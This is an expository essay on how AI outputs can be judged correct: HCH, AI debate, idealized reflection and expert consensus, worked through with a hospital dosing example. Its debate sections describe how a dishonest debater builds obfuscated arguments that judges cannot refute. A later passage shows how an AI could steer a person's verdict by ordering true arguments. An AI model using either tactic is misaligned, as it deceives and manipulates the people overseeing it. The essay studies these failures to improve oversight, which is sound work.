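Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, constructs an idealized judge from an ordinary person called Hugh. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". He presents it as the best way he has found so far to specify a human's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he says it has plenty of problems.

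The procedure starts with a question and whatever Hugh knows or has in front of him. Suppose Hugh is a clinician who must decide whether 40 mg of a drug is too much for a patient. He asks one copy of himself how well her kidneys are working and another how the drug leaves the body. A third checks whether the drug interacts with her other medicines, and asks a further copy about each one. No copy has more than an afternoon's work. Hugh then combines the answers and gives a verdict. By this standard, the dose fails if he says it is too high.

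Hugh's verdict can be right only if the question breaks down into parts he can handle separately. Christiano hopes that the whole arrangement will act like one person thinking for a very long time, but he doesn't claim to know that it will. Some problems may require an understanding that a person gains only by working on the whole problem for years. If Hugh has a false belief about how the drug works, so does every copy, and consulting a million of them won't correct it. The copies also can't examine the patient, so HCH gives Hugh more time and help but no new observations.

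Hugh also has to decide how far to trust what the copies tell him, because one might pass on a persuasive but false argument. If he is very guarded about such arguments, the verdict is more likely to reflect his own judgment, but he will solve fewer problems.

The definition may not give a single verdict. A commenter on Christiano's post observes that it probably has many solutions, some of them weird. In the extreme case where Hugh repeated whatever the machine told him, "too high" and "fine" would both fit the definition. Limiting the number of levels would solve this, but somebody would have to choose the limit, and the verdict could depend on that choice.

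Nobody can build HCH, because it requires a perfect imitation of Hugh. A practical version would use an algorithm to predict what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm, and could be no more capable than the algorithm. In the terms used for the chess programs, HCH is a standard and any version someone builds is a test.

### Debate before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different procedure, in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

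*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that one function will return the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second AI objects to a step that uses a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The second AI replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check the version number in a minute without reading the program.

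We can use debate to define a correct answer as one whose defender wins when both debaters play as well as possible. This definition agrees with the truth only if the debater with the true answer can find the weak point in a false argument and the judge is right about the small claim on which the debate ends.

Debate is attractive because the judge sees so little of the argument. If each claim depends on two further claims, and this continues for 30 levels, the bottom level has over a billion claims, but the debaters follow a single path and the judge settles just one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano recall the mathematical result that encouraged hope in this approach. In a simplified model where the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can still supervise the answers to all problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems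 that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time.

Barnes and Christiano have their judge decide which of two answers is better, because whether a claim is true can be unclear (they mention "The King of France is bald"). But if the better answer simply wins, debaters have an incentive to exaggerate probabilities. Suppose something has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says so while the other says 99.99%. The exaggerated figure will look better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the debaters by how accurate their probabilities are, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

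A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. *Debate update* includes a rule that lets the other debater challenge what a set of true claims implies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict and each report is accurate, the debaters still choose which other information to include and how to frame it, and this can influence what the judge concludes later.

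### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, using questions from physics. They found that a dishonest debater can often make what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error but is so large that nobody can find the error. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. In a slightly adapted version of their example, the dishonest debater says that the number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so he picks a number X below the root and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X, and it has none between X and the root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, because some tests show that a number isn't prime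 without finding its factors, but she can't say which one. If she could always tell, she could keep halving the range and find the secret factor in about a thousand steps.

She can offer a proof that her test is reliable. He can reply that a step in it must be wrong, although he can't say which. In this example she could probably persuade the judge that an error in her proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. For the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano could find no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

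Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument. He picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He repeats this until he has enough false but plausible claims to support a false conclusion. If the argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has only a 5% chance of finding the error. The judge will usually see only correct steps, just as in an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single error, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many errors.

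The debaters can't always avoid the problem by writing out everything for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI can become too long for the AI to ever produce when it has to be written in a form humans can judge.

Debate can still serve as a definition despite obfuscation, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor and win. But obfuscation means that a debate between real AI systems is only a test, which a wrong answer can pass.

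### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then choose one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the RSA example, Bob can give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. To beat him, Alice has to say which figure is too low, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Those probabilities are enough for Bob to reject her conclusion, which needs both claims to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that once Alice has committed to a strategy, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing power than she has. So on average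 a dishonest Alice can't win, even when nobody can find her error.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its independent steps to be correct. If the probability of each step falls from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to about 37%, so the argument isn't stable. An argument that needs only a majority of 100 independent tests to support it would hardly be affected. When a true answer has no stable argument, the judge will reject it. Rejecting such answers may be a sensible precaution in training, but a definition of correctness that did the same would count some correct outputs as failures.

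The theorem also makes a strong assumption about the judge. In the mathematical model, human judgment is a function O that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. The answer to the main question x is "yes" if and only if

M^O(x, y) = 1 for some proof y of length at most T,

where M is a procedure that checks the proof in at most T steps and can consult the human judgment O along the way. The main results also require a similar proof for every question whose answer is "no". Nothing in this definition allows O to be wrong. If the human would say that a dangerous dose is safe, then in the model it is safe. The theorem shows that debate can lead to the conclusion that follows from the human's small judgments, and it leaves open whether those judgments are true.

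An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way the paper defined stability. Three of the authors later found and corrected the error.

### Errors in the small steps

Critics in 2026 have concentrated on this assumption. Bowkis and colleagues, writing about automated safety research, object that existing methods require one person to judge every small question clearly and correctly, even though some of those questions will be fuzzy. In their example, experts may disagree about how much we can learn from an experiment on one AI model about whether another is scheming. They still think breaking up a task is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of such research.

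The same difficulty arises outside safety research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which develops a new debate protocol, uses the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Checking such a project takes some human judgment and would be very hard even for an expert.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a person who checks parts of an AI's argument and sometimes makes mistakes. Each claim is true or false regardless of what the person concludes. The person's judgment is therefore a test of the claim, whereas for Brown-Cohen and colleagues it is part of the standard for correctness. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, the guaranteed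 chance that a true claim survives 20 rounds is only about 67%. The model also needs realistic estimates of how often people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Mistakes that judges share are worse than random ones. If people tend to find pessimistic claims improbable, a debater can exploit this at every step, and asking more people won't help.

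Debate can improve human judgment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% after a debate. The gain was substantial, but the judges were still wrong more than two times in five, far too often for their answers to define the truth.

### The verdict on the hospital's doses

The factual question at the hospital is whether the AI's doses lead to more deaths than the clinicians' own dosing would. A judge told about the thirty deaths and their cause will say yes, so the doses fail. We reach the same verdict, for the same reason, by comparing actual outcomes.

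If the judge has only the information in the AI's calculations, the verdict depends on the AI's evidence, as it can with expected value. For example, a system might set patients' doses and also predict their survival, and it might predict slightly lower survival at the higher doses. A direct translator would report this, and the judge would reject the doses.

With HCH, Hugh could be one of the hospital's clinicians. His copies could study all 10,000 charts and compare every patient with similar ones, which no real clinician has time to do. They might discover that the drug is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. But if the charts don't show the danger and medicine hasn't discovered it, the copies can't find out, and Hugh approves the doses.

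A debate could expose the problem if one of the AIs had found the pattern, because it could show the judge a single table of deaths among patients with weak kidneys. If neither had found it, they could only argue about individual doses. Even if thirty of the 10,000 doses had each killed a patient, a dose chosen at random would be one of them only 0.3% of the time, and the judge would be a clinician who had already approved it. If that clinician's judgments define what is correct, as they do in the model behind prover-estimator debate, then all 10,000 doses count as correct, including any that killed a patient.

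## Judging values by what people would endorse after reflection

In one version of the hospital case, the doses also relieve severe pain for 3,000 patients a year. Suppose somebody has now traced the thirty deaths, and an AI system sends the hospital's board a report that gives these figures correctly and recommends keeping the doses, on the grounds that the relief is worth the deaths. Ruth, a board member, could check every figure and still not know whether this is good advice, because she would also have to decide how to weigh pain against death.

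On a popular view, an AI's policy recommendation, moral argument or personal advice fails if people would reject it after enough reflection of the right kind. The main proposals differ on who should reflect and what kind of reflection is right.

### The observer, the equilibrium and the adviser

Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) is, according to Kawall, perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. For Firth, to call something wrong is to say that every ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which we can call disapproval. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. If it also knew the ethical facts, it would just report them, and the definition would be circular. It is also impartial, calm and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. On this account, the AI's recommendation fails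 if every such observer would disapprove of it.

Because Firth's standard is the same for everyone, two board members who argue about the doses really do disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) presents this as a strength of the theory, since accounts that tie moral claims to somebody's state of mind often have trouble explaining disagreement. But "normal in other respects" allows differences of temperament. If a stern observer would approve of the doses and a tender-hearted one would disapprove, it is false both that every ideal observer would approve and that every one would disapprove.

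John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a process for idealizing a person's moral beliefs. She starts with the judgments she is most confident of, made when she is calm and has nothing to gain, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until nothing needs changing, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. For example, Ruth might start out sure that surgeons may operate on a painful hip despite a small risk of death, and equally sure that nobody may kill one patient to relieve another's headache. She has to find principles that fit both judgments or give one of the judgments up. The AI's recommendation fails if it conflicts with the beliefs she ends up with.

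Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) defines a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about her situation and made no errors of reasoning. A tourist who knew everything about Rome wouldn't want a guidebook, but she would want her actual, ignorant self to buy one. By this standard, advice fails if the person's informed self wouldn't want her actual self to follow it. The same advice can fail for one patient and not for another, since one may care more about pain and the other about living longer.

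### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends idealization from one person to all of humanity. The essay proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI, and the same idea can serve as a standard for individual outputs. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Humanity's volition is what people would want under four changes:

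- They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster, and so see better ways to get what they want.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
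- They have "grown up farther together", because people change one another's minds and nobody's values develop in a padded cell.

These extrapolated wishes count only where they *cohere*, which takes more than a majority. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also discounts wishes that are hard to predict ("spread"), that contradict themselves ("muddle") or that the person would struggle to understand today ("distance"). He discounts objections less than demands. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very much, for reasons we can't grasp. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

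By this standard, the AI's recommendation fails if humanity's extrapolated wishes clearly oppose it. If those wishes are divided or unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky was still revising the rules about coherence in the essay, and wrote that he might abandon the idea the following year.

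### Does reflection find the right answer or make it right?

All these proposals can be understood in two ways. Reflection might be a test, which could give the wrong result, for moral truths that would hold even if nobody reflected. Or a value judgment might be right because people would endorse it after reflection, in which case an ideally reflective person cannot be mistaken about values.

Both views have trouble with someone who is perfectly informed and consistent and wants there to be as much suffering as possible. If reflection makes his values right for him, he is making no mistake, which is hard to believe. If reflection only helps people discover which values are right, we can say that he is mistaken, but we then need a separate account of what makes values right.

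David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) argues that people who hold the second view, that our responses make things valuable, have no good reason to appeal to the responses we would have under ideal conditions. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out the argument, which uses the example of a watch. We put in a fresh battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a better watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a fresh battery couldn't make the reading more accurate. Likewise, if our responses make things valuable, idealized responses would be no more accurate than our actual ones.

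Someone who defends judging value by idealized responses might answer that doing so gives more plausible verdicts, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more in its favour than that. A defender might also answer that people ordinarily try to learn more before they decide what is good. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume there is an independent truth to discover. He accepts that his argument doesn't defeat a theory openly meant to revise our ordinary idea of value.

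Sobel's own answer is that idealization shows a person what her options are really like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have her clear her palate between flavours and would vary the order of tasting. The tester can do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. If a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know how badly they would get on, she wants a marriage she has imagined, and may stop wanting it once she knows what the real one would be like. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig a theory to give particular answers would choose one whose answers are so hard to work out.

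The dispute continued in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch's reply to Sobel. Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealization have both missed how different its roles can be. The difference matters for the AI's recommendation because Sobel's answer is a good reason to give the judge better information, but it doesn't justify every change these theories make. Taking away Fred's hatred, for example, doesn't give him a more accurate picture of Steve. And even if Ruth knew exactly what the pain and the deaths were like, she would still have to decide how much each matters.

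### Can one adviser weigh every life?

Sobel was himself an early critic of ideal advisers, and concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach was unworkable. One of his examples was a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, an adviser must know what each would be like. But after the first few, the adviser can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never been kissed.

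Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) raises a related doubt about whether any single point of view can take in every life a person might lead. People's experiences shape their character, and appreciating a particular life may require a particular character. A contemplative nun and a war reporter each understand something about their own lives that the other doesn't. If the adviser has the nun's character, she may not appreciate the reporter's life, and if she has a mixture of both characters, she may not fully appreciate either life.

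Even if the adviser forgot each life before trying the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would still have to compare the nun's contentment with the reporter's excitement from some point of view. A more modest reply is that most advice requires much less. A patient choosing between two doses needs to understand two possible futures, both fairly close to her present life. In 2009 Sobel still acknowledged serious objections to theories based on informed desires, but he considered those theories the most plausible account available.

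Full information could also make the adviser too strange to trust. In "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something it can't explain to him, and it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether it has seen something precious or its values have gone wrong. Yudkowsky would class its wish as long-distance and give it little weight as a demand. That precaution is sensible, but it also limits how far reflection can correct us.

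### One person, two orders, opposite verdicts

Ruth's reflection could go wrong in a simpler way, without any change to her brain. She wants to judge the AI's recommendation and hears two arguments about it.

According to the argument from choice, a policy is acceptable if everyone affected would have chosen it in advance. This favours the doses, which give each patient a 30% chance of being spared severe pain and an extra 0.3% risk of death. People often accept risks of that size for relief, for example when they have a hip replaced.

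The argument from complaint counts against them. Thirty people die so that others will have less pain, and no patient in pain has as strong a complaint as a patient who dies. A policy is therefore unacceptable if it imposes a greater loss on some people to spare others a smaller one.

If Ruth hears the argument from choice first, she adopts its principle. When she then hears about the thirty patients' complaint, she thinks that they lost a gamble they would have wanted to take, and that losing doesn't make the gamble unfair, so she approves of the recommendation. If she hears the argument from complaint first, she adopts its principle instead. Appeals to what patients would have chosen then sound to her like an excuse, since nobody asked them and thirty of them are dead, so she rejects the recommendation.

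Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the argument for the doses has a strength of 3 and the argument against them has a strength of 2. Whichever argument Ruth hears second counts for half its strength, because by then she has a principle she can use to answer it.

- With the argument for the doses first, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, and she approves.
- With the argument against them first, the total is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and she rejects.

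The order of the arguments for and against decides the verdict unless one is at least twice as strong as the other.

Reflective equilibrium requires Ruth to judge new ideas partly by how well they fit what she already believes, so some influence of order may come with the method. The halving may therefore not be a bias that she should correct by giving both arguments their full strength. She could consider the arguments in both orders, forgetting the first before she starts the second, but she would then have two verdicts and need a way to choose between them.

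Suppose someone reaches two conflicting verdicts on an AI's recommendation, each after reflection. If there is a moral truth for reflection to discover, at least one of her verdicts is wrong, though she may never learn which. But if a verdict is right because she reached it through reflection, both are right by that standard, which implies that the recommendation both is and isn't a failure.

### Choosing the procedure

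Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure for reflection and finds problems with all of them.

We could look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their values. Requiring full information is the strongest candidate, but Ruth already has all the information that matters here. We would have to defend any further requirement separately. Why should she decide when she is calm rather than when she is angry about the deaths? How much should she value a simple principle over a strong intuition? Physicists can justify a preference for simple theories if such theories have tended to predict well, but if no moral truth exists apart from reflection, nobody can justify a preference for simple principles by showing that they get closer to that truth.

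If we used whatever reflection procedure Ruth prefers now, we might find that she has no settled preference, or that she prefers a bad procedure, such as one that protects her opinions from facts that count against them. It would also be odd to let her opinions about how to reflect go unquestioned while they overrule all her other opinions.

Choosing the procedure Ruth would pick after ideal reflection is circular, like choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Choosing a procedure she would endorse after following it is no better, because that test is too easy to pass. If Ruth heard the argument from choice first, she may well think that was the right order, and she may well think the same of the opposite order if she heard the arguments that way.

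Yudkowsky's definition includes a clause of this kind, since it extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would wish them to be extrapolated. He accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion, and he doesn't mind as long as humanity ends up somewhere nice to live. But someone has to judge whether it is nice. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and allow or stop it. He worries that moral progress can look like a disaster to people who haven't been through it. He writes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. With a Last Judge, the final decision would again depend on the approval of an ordinary human, which idealization was supposed to improve on.

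Perhaps most reasonable procedures lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, and he notes that even partial agreement would be useful. His idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would choose to spend his life eating as many bricks as possible. Where they disagree, he thinks he has to choose which of them to listen to, and that no fact about them can settle the choice.

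### When an AI steers the reflection

So far, the order in which Ruth heard the arguments has been accidental. An AI that helps her reflect, as an assistant or as one side of a debate, could choose the order. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If the AI could predict her reactions, it would need only one order that leads her to the verdict it favours, and it could use that order without saying anything false.

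The definition of idealized judgment requires freedom from manipulation, but it's hard to say what counts as manipulation when values are at stake. If a speaker persuades Ruth that two plus two is five, we know something has gone wrong because we can compare her conclusion with the truth. We can't check a moral verdict this way if reflection is what makes it right, because there is no independent truth to compare it with.

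Carlsmith discusses one possible sign of manipulation, that the method would have worked equally well for any conclusion. An AI that could make Ruth either approve or reject the doses by changing the order of its arguments would show this sign. But people also come to love whatever town they grow up in, and few of us would call that brainwashing. Some dubious influences don't show the sign, because their effect depends on their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this change a corruption before reading the novel and an insight afterwards.

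The board could draw the order of the arguments by lot, let several members hear them in different orders, and prevent the AI that wrote the recommendation from choosing what they read. These measures make it harder to steer the board on purpose, but the verdict can still depend on the order, since a lottery also puts one of the arguments first.

### Failing under every admissible reflection

A cautious repair is to consider several forms of reflection instead of looking for a single correct one. We first decide which forms are *admissible*, for example by excluding those that involve threats, drugs or false statements. An output then fails only if people would reject it after every admissible form of reflection, and it passes only if they would accept it after every one.

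Suppose, for example, that the only admissible forms are Ruth's two orders, and that the arguments for and against each recommendation have invented strengths. As before, the argument she hears second counts at half its strength.

| Recommendation | Strength for | Strength against | Total, "for" first | Total, "against" first | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the doses because they relieve pain | 3 | 2 | +2 | −0.5 | None |
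| Keep equally deadly doses that relieve no pain but save $2 a patient | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Fails |
| Tell patients the risk and let each choose | 4 | 1 | +3.5 | +1 | Passes |

The rule gives firm answers in the second and third rows without settling whether the argument from choice or the argument from complaint should come first. But it gives no verdict on the recommendation the board actually received. We can't fix this by counting every recommendation that doesn't fail as acceptable. If Ruth's preference simply reverses when the AI recommends stopping the doses, the rule gives no verdict on that recommendation either, so two opposite recommendations would both count as acceptable.

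Admitting more forms of reflection can enlarge the group without a verdict but never shrink it. Suppose each of ten forms independently has a 90% chance of rejecting a bad recommendation. All ten would then reject it only about 35% of the time. Admitting fewer forms would produce more verdicts, but choosing which to exclude is itself a value judgment, on which reflective people may disagree.

The rule makes steering less useful to an AI that wants its output to pass, because acceptance in one carefully chosen order is no longer enough. But one such order is still enough to keep the output from counting as a failure, so the lack of a verdict shouldn't count in the output's favour. Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open when people's wishes don't cohere is a reasonable way to act without a verdict, but it doesn't supply one.

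### The verdict on the hospital's doses

In the original case, the doses cause thirty extra deaths and have no stated benefit. It is hard to imagine people who knew the facts accepting this after any admissible form of reflection, so the dosing fails by this standard. Idealizing the judge's values adds little here, because almost everyone already thinks thirty pointless deaths are bad.

If the doses also spare 3,000 patients severe pain, Ruth's two orders give opposite results, so the rule gives no verdict on the dosing. A single ideal observer would give one only if every observer who met Firth's description reacted the same way. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might also give one if they cohered.

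Railton's standard works differently, because each patient has her own adviser. The adviser is fully informed, so she knows whether the dose will kill this patient and doesn't have to weigh a 0.3% risk. She will almost certainly want the patient to refuse a fatal dose, and she will want her to take one that will only relieve severe pain. The same policy therefore produces some doses that fail the standard and many more that meet it. The board still can't decide from this whether to keep the policy, because nobody at the hospital knows which patients will die when they set the doses.

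## Judging an output by expert consensus

By the standard of expert consensus, an output fails if the recognized specialists of the day agree that it is wrong. This standard is easier to apply than that of an ideal observer, because a hospital board, for example, can quickly ask a group of specialists for their opinion but has no ideal observer to consult. AI developers use something close to this standard whenever they mark a system's answers against a key that experts wrote.

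### From a panel to an answer key

In the textbook version, organizers recruit qualified people and have each answer the questions alone, so that one person's mistake doesn't spread to the others. Where the answers differ, an adjudicator hears the reasons for each and picks an answer. The organizers then fix the resulting answers as the key and count anything that differs from it as an error.

Real projects often take shortcuts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, each with an answer and a written solution. Only questions that several leading AI models got wrong went to human review. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees commented on each question, and in a second round organizers and reviewers chose which ones to keep. Because each submission already contained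 an answer, reviewing it was easier than working one out, but also less independent. When an AI takes the exam, another AI model compares its answers with the answer key.

Adding experts doesn't guarantee independent judgments. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which several people checked the same scientific claims. When the second reader's specialty was even slightly different, they often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without improving accuracy.

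### Evidence of failure, or failure itself?

Expert agreement can be evidence that an output fails, or it can be the standard that decides whether it fails. It is the standard for some questions, such as whether Pluto is a planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, so an AI that calls Pluto a planet in an astronomy exam is wrong because of that vote. But no vote could change Pluto's orbit or what a dose does to a patient, so on those questions expert agreement is only evidence.

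A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 helps to show the difference. Suppose an odd number of experts, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of experts who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of n. With eleven experts, we add up the probabilities that exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven are right.

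| Number of experts | Majority right if each expert is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each expert is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

By Condorcet's jury theorem, the consensus of experts who judge independently is good evidence if each expert does better than a coin toss, and it improves as the panel grows. If each does worse, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. The theorem can't be used to determine which case applies.

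The jury theorem also makes sense only if the right answer is something other than the result of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) review many versions of the theorem in *Jury Theorems* and describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as its main metaphysical assumption. If we dropped that assumption and counted the majority's answer as correct because the majority chose it, the majority would be right 100% of the time, however ignorant its members. The right-hand column would also be impossible, because at least six of any eleven voters are on the winning side, so voters would be "right" at least about 55% of the time on average. Anyone who cites the jury theorem in favour of consensus is therefore treating consensus as evidence of the right answer.

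The theorem helps with Ruth's question about how to weigh pain against death only if the question has a right answer and specialists are more likely than not to find it. Pharmacologists are trained in what drugs do, which doesn't necessarily make them better at making that judgment.

### Shared mistakes

The 75% figure depends on the experts' mistakes being independent, and specialists who read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the remaining third, where the published evidence is misleading. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, but a panel of eleven is right on about 66% of questions instead of 75%. No larger panel can exceed two-thirds, because adding members makes the panel more likely to be wrong on the questions with misleading evidence.

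Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two conditions on voters, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. In the example, the experts are competent across all the questions, but they aren't independent, because the same misleading evidence affects them all. Within one kind of question, their errors can be independent, but they aren't competent on the misleading questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's conclusions about large groups are controversial, and under some later theorems even an enormous group can be wrong.

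### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts have had to decide how much weight to give expert opinion when a patient sues a doctor. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) traces the test's modern authority to this direction and notes that the test has drawn considerable criticism. Critics complained that it let doctors set their own standards.

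A treatment fails the test only if no responsible group of doctors would accept it, so it doesn't need majority support. If one responsible group would operate and another would wait, a doctor can do either without being negligent. The test therefore comes close to requiring that specialists agree a treatment is wrong before it fails.

However, a doctor can give the wrong treatment without being negligent. In 1957, a doctor could follow accepted practice, harm the patient and be blameless, because nobody could have expected her to know better. Professional opinion is a reasonable basis for blame, for the same reason that John wants a doctor who acts sensibly on what she knows, but it doesn't show that the treatment was good for the patient.

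The House of Lords reconsidered the test forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). According to Lord Browne-Wilkinson's judgment, two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital in January 1984 when his breathing failed and his heart stopped, causing catastrophic brain damage. A nurse had called a senior doctor, who did not come. The court had to ask whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway, and the medical experts disagreed.

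The judgment in *Bolitho* allows a court to reject an expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis, even if distinguished doctors hold it. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary adds that this will happen only rarely, and that experts must now be ready to give reasons and defend them. In *Bolitho*, the court accepted the expert opinion in the doctor's favour because inserting the tube was a major procedure with its own risks, so there was a sensible case for not doing it.

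After *Bolitho*, expert opinion is strong evidence of proper practice, though a judge can overrule it. But judges can only test the reasoning presented to them. A logical argument can still lead to a fatal dose if it leaves out a fact that nobody in the profession knows.

### When mathematicians recheck a key

Expert consensus should work well in mathematics, since mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof works. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research organization Epoch AI developed with over 60 mathematicians. A script marks each answer by comparing it with the known solution. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

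In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human experts went through them, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

The set had grown since 2024, and the two reviews may not have counted the same things as errors, so the 5% and 42% figures aren't directly comparable. But the most likely explanation for much of the gap is that the earlier reviewers, who were also experts, missed many errors. While the old key was in use, an AI that correctly solved a problem whose listed answer was wrong would have been marked wrong.

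These corrections relied on mathematical arguments, which someone without a reputation can make. One reader noticed that a formula in the first public sample problem made no sense. The problem's author agreed and thanked him, as both recount in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The reader didn't need most mathematicians to agree with him, because the author could see the mistake for himself once it was pointed out.

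### When the literature contradicts the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used one of its own agents and independent specialists to check the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

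The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* mentions, as one possible cause of the errors, that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

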